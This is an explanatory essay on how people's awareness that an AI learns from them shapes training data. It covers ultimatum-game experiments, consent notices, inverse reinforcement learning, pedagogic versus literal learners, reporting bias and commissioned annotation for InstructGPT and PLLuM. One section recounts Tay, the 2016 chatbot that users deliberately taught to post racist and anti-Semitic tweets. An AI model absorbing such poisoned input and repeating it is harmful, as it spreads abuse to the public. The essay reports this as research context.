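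*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. In all five, people who believed they were training an AI proposer changed their behavior to make the AI fairer, whether or not they could benefit.

Treiman and colleagues then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their responses would not train an AI. The second session came two or three days after the first, according to GovTech. People who had trained an AI in the first session played as they had before.

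This is unlike the hospital results, where staff in the German intensive care unit went back to their usual hand hygiene as soon as the student observer left. If the ultimatum players had rejected unfair offers only because they felt watched, they would probably have stopped once the researchers told them that nothing was learning from them. The two situations differ in many ways, so this is only weak evidence for the training explanation.

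Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new behavior had become habitual, but the first session took only about five minutes, which isn't long to form a habit. A participant may instead have decided in the first session what a decent offer was and seen no reason to decide again. Or she might have wanted to be consistent with her earlier choices. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the game in the second session. A habit of rejecting low offers would probably not affect how she played a different game, while a new opinion about fairness might.

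A few minutes of teaching an AI may affect what a person does days later, which makes it harder to collect her ordinary behavior. Researchers who want to compare how someone acts with how she teaches should therefore record the ordinary behavior first. Outside the laboratory, nobody controls which comes first. Someone who has spent a week training a chatbot may write slightly different forum posts than she would have before, and the people who collect those posts won't know that the training affected them.

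### What did people think they were teaching?

In the experiments described so far, Treiman and colleagues asked participants to respond to offers but told them that the AI would learn to *make* offers. The participants were therefore giving the AI feedback rather than performing an action for it to copy. A rater does much the same in preference training when she marks one of two chatbot answers as worse.

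The effect of this feedback depends on how the AI learns. An AI designed to maximize its own earnings would learn from frequent rejections that low offers earn it little. Another AI might be designed to make offers that people consider fair, or even to minimize the participant's earnings. The researchers deliberately didn't specify how the AI would learn, so participants had to act on their own guesses. Treiman and colleagues predict that people would punish unfair offers more if they knew the AI was designed to maximize its own reward. If so, a person would give different feedback to different learning algorithms even though her opinion about fairness stayed the same.

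Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the AI's role in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* They told some participants that they would train an AI responder, which would later receive proposals from them or from other participants. Because the AI would do the same job they did, the participants' choices were demonstrations in the ordinary sense.

This reverses the incentives. Someone who wants as much money as possible should accept every offer, because she gets paid now and trains an AI that will accept whatever she offers it later. A fair-minded participant who rejects low offers loses money in both sessions. In the earlier experiments, participants who expected to face the AI had reason to reject low offers whether they were selfish or fair-minded.

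In three experiments, participants training an AI responder rejected unfair offers. This is good evidence that they were not simply trying to get the most money out of the AI, but weaker evidence that training changed their behavior, because people also reject unfair offers when they aren't training anything.

Treiman and colleagues take the result to suggest that people rely more on intuition when they train an AI. They reason that rejecting an unfair offer is intuitive, while accepting it requires deliberate thought about current and future rewards. But someone could also think carefully and decide that a few cents matter less than teaching an AI to reject unfair offers. The Frankfurt experiment gives some support to this possibility. The dictators who might end up with the future receiver's payoff made the least selfish choices, and they took about 41% longer to choose than dictators whose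 position was certain. Klockmann and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and an uncertain payoff takes longer to think through whatever a person's values are. Still, those dictators don't seem to have followed their first instinct.

People's beliefs about what an AI values can also change how they act, even when they aren't trying to teach it. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied people being assessed, mainly in situations like job applications. People presented themselves as more analytical when the assessor was an AI, because they believed that AI particularly values analytical characteristics.

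The job applicant wants to impress the machine, while the ultimatum player wants to influence how it treats others. Both act on a theory about the machine that may be wrong. If a company later used its applicants' answers as training data, a model could learn that people are more analytical than they are. It would also miss whatever the applicants played down, which could be as relevant to their values as what they emphasized.

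### Consent without reading

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn that their behavior will train an AI from a privacy notice or a consent form. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that a consent process could change the data in three ways. People who agree may differ from those who refuse. Those who agree may change their behavior because they know about the training, or they may change it only if they read how the training will use their data.

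To separate these, the researchers again used the ultimatum game and told only some participants about AI training. They varied whether participants could opt in and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, but most chose not to read the information.

Participants who opted in without reading behaved much like those who knew nothing about AI training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. So neither agreeing to the training nor knowing about it was by itself associated with a change in behavior.

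This seems to conflict with the 2023 study, in which participants changed their behavior even though the researchers told them very little about the training. The likely difference is attention. In the 2023 study, the screen reminded participants of the AI in every round. Someone who agrees to a form without reading it may not be thinking about AI by the time she decides whether to take $2. Reading about future participants may have the same effect as the reminders, by keeping the AI in mind while she chooses.

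Alternatively, the people who read the information may have differed from the others to begin with. Someone who bothers to find out what will happen to her data may also tend to turn down bad offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure alters training data only when users engage with it, but comparing people who chose to read with people who chose not to can't fully establish that reading caused the change. One way to find out would be to compare everyone who had the option to read, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Random assignment would make these groups similar at the start, so self-selection could not explain a difference between them. That difference would probably be small, because most people skip the information.

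In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much information they offered. People spent a similar amount of time reading detailed and brief disclosures, and changed their behavior in similar ways. A longer notice is therefore unlikely to make people teach an AI more carefully, at least if they spend no more time reading it.

When a company collects data with consent, most of its users will have agreed to AI training and then carried on as usual, while a minority behave differently, either because they have thought about the training or because they are the sort of people who would. The company can't tell the two groups apart from consent records alone, since both agreed. Whichever explanation is right, a record of who opened the details would be more useful, because it would show which choices are probably closer to ordinary behavior.

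It also affects how to classify ordinary web text. A person who accepts a website's terms has formally received notice that a machine may learn from her posts. If she is like most participants in *Opting In?*, her posts will still be close to behavior recorded without her knowledge.

### Tay

People who know that a machine is learning from them sometimes try to make it behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations with users. Some users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic. Tay began to produce offensive tweets, and Microsoft shut down the account within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues use Tay as an example of how people change their behavior to shape what an AI becomes.

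The episode shows that an idealized demonstration needn't express admirable ideals. Tay's teachers wanted a large company's chatbot to say appalling things in public, so they demonstrated that behavior. It is less clear how far they departed from their normal behavior. Some may never have written such things elsewhere and found it funny to make a chatbot repeat them, while others may have posted the same opinions every day. We can't tell these groups apart without a record of their other tweets.

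The circumstances were also very different from those of the experiments. Users could teach Tay for free and entertain each other with the results, which appeared in public. An ultimatum player had to give up money, and no other participant saw what she had taught. The experiments used people who had signed up for research, while Tay attracted people who thought corrupting a chatbot sounded like fun, and that group was unlikely to give a fair summary of public opinion.

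Companies that train AI on their users' behavior have to worry more about which users take an interest in the training than about the average user. In *Opting In?*, most people ignored the details of the training, and those who took an interest happened to favor fairness. A public chatbot may attract people who take an interest for other reasons. If a few of them produce much of the data, they can outweigh the majority who would have taught the chatbot to be nice.

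### From two keys to a paragraph

The ultimatum players in the 2023 study communicated with the AI by pressing one of two keys. Their choices taught it something different from what the control group's would have, and in that sense they gave it an idealized version of human behavior. But this evidence comes from games with tiny stakes, and people tend to accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so someone who rejects 15 cents might well accept $1,500.

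One reason to expect a larger effect in writing is that a blogger who wants a model to value generosity can praise it without giving anything away. But she also has human readers to think about, and she is unlikely to think about a future model while absorbed in an argument with one of them. The experiments didn't measure anyone's everyday writing, so they don't show which influence is stronger.

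Writers would also disagree about what to teach. In the ultimatum game, nearly everyone can recognize a $1 offer as unfair. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with deciding who should receive a donated kidney, where people disagree about how much a patient's age, waiting time and urgency of need should count. If people who wanted to teach an AI about fairness all exaggerated their own views, the disagreement might grow while the average barely moved, and an engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that nobody had changed.

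Some everyday data already contains a simpler kind of deliberate teaching. According to the newspaper report that GovTech reprinted, Treiman got the idea for the research from her own social media feed, where she swipes quickly past videos she doesn't want the recommendation algorithm to show her again. An engineer who took every quick swipe as a sign of boredom could misread her viewing log, because she may skip a video that caught her attention to avoid seeing more like it.

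She also gave an example of how good intentions could produce a worse machine. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. But drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, so a car trained only on careful driving could be more dangerous there, presumably because it would brake when the driver behind expected it to keep going. She suggested that a car might have to learn to run yellow lights in places where most drivers do. Even if engineers decided that their car should stop at every yellow light, it would still need to account for other drivers running them.

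## What can a learner infer from a demonstration that it cannot infer from an ordinary act?

Copying drivers who run short yellow lights would not reveal to a self-driving car whether they were in a hurry, worried about the car behind or looking the other way. To act sensibly at an unfamiliar junction, the car needs to estimate, at least roughly, what drivers are trying to achieve. Engineers call the problem of inferring goals from behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for the behavior with the highest score. In the inverse problem, it observes behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

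The reward function represents a person's aims. If someone goes to the kitchen every morning and makes coffee, a robot can infer that she values coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot should then help her get coffee rather than want coffee for itself. The paper also notes that many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. She might go to the kitchen for the coffee, the warmth of the cup or a break from her desk.

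Someone giving a demonstration is also trying to change what the learner believes, and a learner that takes this into account can draw conclusions that an ordinary act wouldn't support. Standard methods assume instead that the person is pursuing her aims more or less efficiently, as she would if nothing were learning from her, which is reasonable when she doesn't know she is being recorded.

### Three formulas for doing and showing

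*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes the difference with three formulas. Its examples involve a person moving around a grid one square at a time.

The first formula gives the probability that someone who is simply doing a task will choose a particular act:

Do(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

Here *s* is the person's situation, such as the square she is on, *a* is an act, and *R* is her reward function. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she can expect if she does *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The function exp makes each total a positive number, and dividing by the sum (Σ) of these numbers over every act *a′* available to her makes the probabilities sum to 1. λ measures how erratic she is. If it is close to 0, she almost always chooses the best act, and if it is very large, she chooses almost at random. A route *j* is a series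 of situations and acts, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives the probability of the whole route, Do(*j* | *R*).

The second formula describes an observer who sees the route and infers the aim:

Infer(R | j) = Do(j | R) × P(R) ÷ Σ [Do(j | R′) × P(R′)]

*P*(*R*) is the probability the observer gave to *R* before seeing anything, and the sum covers every reward function *R′* that the observer considers possible. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. An aim becomes more probable if it would have made the observed route likely and the other aims would not.

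The third formula describes a teacher who chooses a route with that observer in mind:

Show(j | R) = Infer(R | j)ᵅ ÷ Σ Infer(R | j′)ᵅ

The sum covers every route *j′* the teacher could take. The exponent α measures how selective she is. When α is 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she more often takes the route that makes her real aim most probable to the observer. The formula assumes that the observer thinks she is just doing the task.

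Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with even numbers. Someone picking even numbers at random is as likely to pick 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202. But a teacher should choose 2, 18 and 202, because a pupil who saw only 2s would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

The same thing can happen with routes. Suppose a grid has two goals, X and Y. Someone heading for X can take an inner or an outer route, which are equally short, and she takes each 45% of the time. Only the inner route begins with a step that would also make sense on the way to Y. Someone heading for Y ends up at X by mistake 8% of the time by the inner route and 2% of the time by the outer route.

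If both goals were equally likely to begin with, an observer who sees the outer route gives X a probability of 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.02), or 96%. An observer who sees the inner route gives X a probability of 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.08), or 85%. A person who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either route, but a teacher with an α of 10 takes the outer one 77% of the time. These percentages are invented, but Ho and colleagues prove in general that a teacher favors the outer route if people heading for X take it at least as often as the inner one and people heading for Y take the inner one more often.

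### Do people teach this way?

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments, each with 60 recruits. They lost one participant from the first experiment and two from the second because of missing data.

The first grid had three possible goals, and the researchers told every participant which one held the reward. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching it. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know where the reward was did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people showing the task would prefer a less ambiguous route. They took it in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds per goal, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people showing the task swerved more on the way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal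 that they were heading straight for the goal, which is hard on a grid that doesn't allow diagonal moves.

The second experiment was closer to teaching a norm, because participants had to convey which tile colors were safe. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, making eight possible combinations. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward. Participants knew which colors were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves to learn which colors were safe, then use that knowledge on a different grid.

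People doing the task took efficient routes to the yellow tile. People demonstrating the task made detours across several safe colors and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the people doing the task. Both groups earned about the same, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people will act inefficiently to teach, but not how much reward they would give up to do so.

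Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is only doing the task. It recovered the real rewards more accurately from the showing routes than from the ordinary ones. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching even if it does not model teaching. For example, a detour over orange and purple tiles is still evidence to the algorithm that both colors are safe.

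### Grass and pavement

A learner that knows it is being taught can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) explains this with a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether they may also walk on some grass.

A *literal* demonstrator simply goes where she wants. If the grass is open to walkers, she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, and if it isn't, she takes the pavement. A *pedagogic* demonstrator wants the robot to learn the rule, so she always walks on the grass when people are allowed to. A learner is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of demonstrator it assumes it is watching.

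Suppose each learner starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. For the literal learner, there was a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance that the grass was allowed and the person took the pavement anyway, and a ½ × 1 = ½ chance that the grass was forbidden and she had to take the pavement. So the probability that the grass is allowed is ¼ ÷ (¼ + ½), or one in three. The pedagogic learner assumes that a teacher would have used the grass if she could, so it puts that probability at zero. If the person had walked on the grass, both learners would have put it at one.

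A literal learner can eventually reach nearly the same conclusion from enough ordinary behavior. After five people have independently taken the pavement, it assigns a probability of about 3% that the grass is allowed. That figure depends on how often people would use the grass if it were allowed. If only one walker in ten would do so, because most want to avoid wet shoes, five walks on the pavement lower the probability only from 50% to 37%.

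A learner can infer more from what is missing in a demonstration than from what is missing in an ordinary record, which matters for learning norms. Suppose a woman returns a lost wallet and the owner never offers her a reward. A robot that saw this by chance would learn almost nothing about whether she thinks it is acceptable to take one. If she staged the scene to teach the robot everything a finder may do, the missing reward would suggest that finders shouldn't take one. But if she had just forgotten about rewards, the robot would learn a rule she never meant to teach.

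### What children make of omissions

Children make similar inferences. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. An adult told one group that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then said she had to stop and take care of something else. For a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration.

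The children then played with the toy alone. Those who had received the complete lesson found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions. The averages were 1.3 after the interrupted lesson, 1.2 after the accident and 1.15 with no demonstration. The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because both groups saw an adult deliberately teach the same function, but only the children who saw her finish had reason to think there was nothing else to show.

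*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* qualifies this result. That study also gave preschoolers a toy with four functions. Instruction with a demonstration reduced the number of functions the children discovered, but instruction without one did not. This fits the explanation based on omissions, since a teacher who hasn't demonstrated any functions hasn't left any out.

Commissioned data may often resemble the interrupted lesson. A worker writing answers for a chatbot has limited time and a fixed list of prompts, so she may leave out a good way to behave because nobody asked about it. A learner that treated her answers as a complete lesson would wrongly rule out the good behavior she omitted.

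It also matters whom the demonstration is meant to teach. In a second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, with 64 preschoolers, children whom an adult taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions of the toy. Those who watched her teach another child found nearly as few, 0.75. Those who watched her teach their own parent found 1.31, and those who watched her squeak the toy for her own amusement found 1.00.

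Bonawitz and colleagues favor the explanation that teachers choose examples to suit what a pupil already knows. A child can assume that a lesson for another child would suit her too, but a lesson for an adult may leave out things that adults know and she doesn't. They could not fully rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, though these children learned about the squeak just as well.

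Deliberate teaching can mislead a pedagogic learner if the teacher had a different pupil in mind. Much of the teaching on the web is meant for human adults. A guide to returning lost property may not mention that you shouldn't copy down a credit card number, because its readers already know that. A model that assumed the guide was a complete lesson written for it might conclude that the card number doesn't matter.

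Demonstrations can also make norms more resistant to contrary evidence. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) showed 48 three-year-olds invented activities such as "daxing", pushing a block across a board with a stick. An adult called half of the children by name, said "Look!" and demonstrated the action. The other half saw a stranger do it at a separate table, apparently for her own purposes. Five puppets then took turns doing the activity differently, for example by tilting the board so that the block slid off.

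Children in both groups objected that the puppets were doing it wrong, but those who had received a demonstration kept objecting for longer as more puppets ignored the supposed rule. An ordinary act was therefore enough to suggest a norm, and a demonstration made the children less willing to give it up. The children had supplied this norm themselves, inferring that everyone should do it the first adult's way even though there were other ways to do it.

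### Why would anyone teach a robot?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* to explain when teaching is worthwhile. A human and a robot act in the same world, and each can see what the other does. At each step, both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their two actions and a quantity θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. Both try to maximize their total reward, though later rewards may count for less. Both get more reward if the robot finds out what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being instructed to.

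In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that θ was somewhere between 0 and 0.5, guess that she strongly preferred staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

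Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help a robot learn quickly, even if the robot's software assumes that people never do this.

They also tested this in simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned the preferences better from a simulated human who took its learning into account than from one who collected as much reward as possible. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games, which let them study larger ones. In their solutions, the human still taught, and the robot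 earned more reward for her by treating her behavior as teaching.

These results describe the best strategies for two players who understand each other. A real robot has to infer whether a person is teaching it, and it may be wrong.

### Which wrong guess is worse?

Milli and Dragan proved a general answer. Call the literal and pedagogic demonstrators *H*₀ and *H*₁, and the literal and pedagogic learners *R*₀ and *R*₁. *U*(*H*, *R*) is the payoff that a demonstrator and a learner share, which could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of what the learner infers. Then:

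U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic learner is the best possible partner for a pedagogic demonstrator, by definition, so replacing it with a literal learner can't increase the payoff.
2. A pedagogic demonstrator adapts her behavior to a literal learner and does at least as well with it as a literal demonstrator would.
3. The literal learner is the best possible partner for a literal demonstrator, so replacing it with a pedagogic learner can't increase the payoff.

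The learner misjudges the demonstrator in the second and fourth pairs. Mistaking teaching for ordinary behavior is therefore never worse than mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching.

The grass example shows how large the differences can be. Each learner assigns a probability to the grass being allowed, and the truth is 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it isn't. The learner's score is the squared gap between that probability and the truth, averaged over both cases with equal weight.

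| Demonstrator | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

A literal learner with a pedagogic demonstrator is too cautious. When the demonstrator stays on the pavement because the grass is forbidden, the learner still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed. A pedagogic learner with a literal demonstrator can make the opposite mistake and become certain of something false, such as that the grass is forbidden when the demonstrator could have used it but happened to take the pavement.

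The ranking leaves out how common each kind of demonstrator is, so it doesn't mean that engineers should always choose a literal learner. With the errors in the table, a pedagogic learner does better on average if more than 60% of demonstrators are teaching. The ranking also assumes that the learner has an accurate model of the demonstrator it expects, and real people may not behave like either model.

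### When real people try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the learners on the colored-tile routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each learner had to identify which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors was the real one. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic learner was less accurate on routes from people simply doing the task than a literal learner was on routes from people trying to teach.

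When both learners saw the routes of people who were trying to teach, the literal learner was, surprisingly, slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner had been more accurate in simulations where the demonstrators followed the teaching model exactly, so it lost its advantage because real people differed from that model.

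Some people who were trying to teach didn't behave much like teachers. The teaching model described 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were simply doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of demonstrators followed the teaching model, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed.

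This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the best reason to prefer a literal learner.

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic learner a more realistic model of people made it no better at working out which colors were safe. The new model, a mixture of the literal and teaching models, did predict the would-be teachers' moves much better than either model alone.

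They then proved that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring why. Suppose three people have aim A and six have aim B. One of the A group and two of the B group perform the same ambiguous act, and everyone else does something that reveals their aim. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group will perform the ambiguous act, so a learner that starts with even odds on the two aims will stay undecided when it sees the act. A less accurate model predicts the act correctly for the A group but expects it from two-thirds of the B group. A learner using this model gives B a probability of two-thirds, which is correct because two of the three people who performed the act have aim B. The model's error cancels out the error in the starting odds, which treated the aims as equally common when B was twice as common as A.

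People also seem to benefit more from a good demonstration than from knowing that the demonstrator is trying to teach. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), *Communication in Action*, new participants watched the colored-tile routes and judged which colors were safe. Their odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the route came from someone showing the task. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, yet it raised their confidence about as much as watching someone show the task did.

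In a second task, participants watched routes to learn how reliably certain tiles let a player jump over danger. Showing helped again, but telling participants that the demonstrator was communicating made no difference. *Communication in Action* suggests that this information had little room to help because there were only two possibilities and showing had already made the answer much clearer.

An engineer who commissions demonstrations can therefore get much of their benefit without building a learner that recognizes teaching. A simpler learner infers less from what the demonstrators leave out, but it also avoids false certainty about what they forgot to show. This evidence comes from small grids with a few possible aims, and it doesn't settle how a language model should treat a mixture of lessons and ordinary conversation.

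### Teaching an aim one doesn't follow

All of these models assume that the demonstrator teaches the same aim that guides her ordinary behavior. Ho and colleagues use one reward function, *R*, for both doing and showing. The cooperative game likewise rewards the robot for giving the human what she really wants. Pedagogic demonstrations fit this assumption, but in an idealized demonstration she teaches a different aim from the one that guides her ordinary behavior.

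A man who would keep the cash from a lost wallet might still show a robot how to return it. A literal learner would infer that he values returning wallets, and a pedagogic learner might be even more certain. Both would be wrong about how he behaves, though they might be right about how he wants the robot to behave. An engineer could define *R* as what the man wants from the robot, but then his ordinary behavior would no longer be reliable evidence about *R*, and the formula for doing would not apply to him. Modeling him properly would require one reward function for his own conduct and another for the conduct he wants to teach. A demonstration by itself can't show whether the two differ.

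A pedagogic learner could misread the ultimatum players who, when training an AI, turned down $4 offers they might otherwise have accepted. It would expect a teacher to choose the clearest examples of her usual standard, such as rejecting $1, and not to reject an offer she would normally accept, since that would teach the wrong standard. It would therefore conclude that she always turns down $4, even if she would have accepted it when she wasn't training an AI.

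## How do commissioned demonstrations differ from what people write unprompted?

A company that wants its chatbot to give sensible advice about lost wallets can collect what people have already written about them or pay someone to write new advice. Paid writers know that a machine will learn from their work, but their text also differs from a forum thread in several other ways. If models trained on the two kinds of text gave different advice, the writers' awareness of the machine might explain little of the difference.

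| Property | Unprompted text | Commissioned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Anyone who feels like it | People the company selected |
| Who picks the subject | The writer | The company or its users |
| Pay | Usually nothing | A wage or a fee |
| Audience | Friends, followers or strangers | A reviewer and an imagined user |
| What the writer risks | Embarrassment or a quarrel | Rejected work or the job itself |
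| What tends to be missing | Routine conduct, and anything the writer would rather hide | Whatever the guidelines exclude or no prompt asks about |

### What people don't bother to write down

People rarely write about what everybody already knows, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) illustrates it with examples from earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme. Grass is usually green, but writers seldom say so. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news stories mention plane crashes far more often.

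*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured the bias by counting how often large collections of text mentioned the colors of objects. Writers mentioned an object's color less often when it had one typical color than when it came in several. On most measures, the colors in the text also matched reality less closely for the one-color objects, so the text was less informative about the colors people found most obvious.

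Something similar probably happens with conduct. Most people who see a stranger's umbrella in a café leave it there, and hardly any post about it, whereas someone whose umbrella disappears might well complain online. A learner that counted these stories would badly overestimate how often people steal umbrellas. Like the forum posts about returned wallets, the stories would be a better guide to the norm than to how often people follow it.

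*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that impossible events hardly ever appear in training text, so models correctly treat them as improbable. But ordinary events also go unmentioned while unusual ones get a lot of attention, which makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A learner might therefore find as little text about something everyone does as about something nobody would do. People can have a similar problem. The paper cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the colors of animals match the inadequate information in sighted people's speech.

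Larger models overcome some of this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that large models of the time, such as GPT-3, were significantly better than smaller ones at naming an object's typical color and matched human judgments more closely. A model might infer the color of grass from a remark about a frog that blends into the lawn. It may find fewer clues about how often people leave umbrellas alone, because most of those moments don't affect anything people write.

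Pretraining also weights people by how much they write. Unless engineers correct for this, someone who posts a thousand comments has roughly a thousand times the influence of someone who posts one, and people who only read have none. Those who post most about honesty may care about it more than most people do, or they may just enjoy arguing.

Even sincere writers can misdescribe themselves. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, participants tended to mistake the cautious style they preferred for their own. If they had written blog posts about their driving, they would have described it inaccurately without meaning to.

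Commissioned text can fill some of the gaps in what people write unprompted. *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests asking people directly about the properties of ordinary things and adding their answers to the training data. A company could also pay for a dull paragraph about leaving other people's umbrellas alone, and give every writer the same number of questions. It would still be collecting what people say about umbrellas rather than a record of what they do with them.

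### Choosing the demonstrators

A company that commissions demonstrations also chooses who writes them. To train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the model's answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Ouyang and colleagues marked which texts in a test set were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, judgmental or political. They then looked for job candidates who agreed with their markings and with their rankings of answers. Candidates also had to write answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were roughly 75% agreement and an average score of 6. Someone whose idea of a tactful answer differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to be hired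 and to influence the model. The researchers acknowledge that their method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

The contractors also had to follow the company's priorities, which reversed during the project, though the contractors' own values presumably did not. The researchers told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

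Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair.

It is less clear how much the selection changed what the model learned. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had not taken the screening test, and these people preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original contractors did. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among the contractors who had passed the test. However, both groups came from the same hiring companies and mostly judged things like stories and lists of ideas. Raters recorded whether each answer expressed a moral judgment, but this and several other categories were too rare to reveal significant differences between models. These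 similar results are therefore weak evidence that the two groups shared moral views.

The contractors wrote some of the prompts themselves, while others came from OpenAI's customers. For the customers' prompts, a contractor had to guess what a stranger wanted and then write what a good assistant would reply. The customers had seen a recurring notice that OpenAI might use their data for training, so even they weren't writing entirely unknowingly.

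### Coffee, tea and ethics

A more recent project published detailed writing guidelines. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The project employed over 50 annotators, all university graduates and most with degrees in linguistics or other humanities. They trained for four weeks, and more experienced colleagues with doctorates reviewed everything they wrote. Pęzik and colleagues call the result "organic" because people wrote it, though other researchers often reserve the term "organic data" for what people produce for their own purposes.

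The guidelines left little room for the annotators' opinions. If a user asked whether coffee is better than tea, annotators had to answer neutrally, for example by saying that it depends on individual preferences. Reviews had to consist of facts, such as the plot, awards and sales figures, instead of a verdict. On ethical dilemmas, annotators had to avoid absolute claims and prefer phrases such as "in most societies it is not accepted". To write that something was forbidden, they had to cite a source, such as a regulation with its date.

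Suppose someone asks whether he can keep the cash from a wallet he found. A forum member might reply, "Give it back, you thief." A PLLuM annotator would more likely write that it is better not to keep it. Both answers recommend returning the money, but they reflect different norms about how harshly to judge a stranger. The forum member chose her own tone, whereas the annotator took hers from the guidelines and would write in much the same tone even if she privately agreed with the forum member.

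Guidelines also determine which subjects demonstrations leave out. In writing tasks, PLLuM annotators avoided crime, alcohol, drugs and violence. After training on the instruction data alone, four PLLuM models gave unsafe answers to 71–79% of harmful requests. The rate fell to about 1% after preference training with a strong emphasis on safety. The omissions may have contributed to the high initial rate, but no comparison isolates their effect.

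The annotators also wrote both sides of many conversations. The assistant's messages had to be polite, neutral and grammatical, but the user's didn't, so some of the carelessness in the user's messages is deliberate. The prompts therefore partly reflect how Polish graduates imagine other people talk to chatbots, not just how people actually talk to them.

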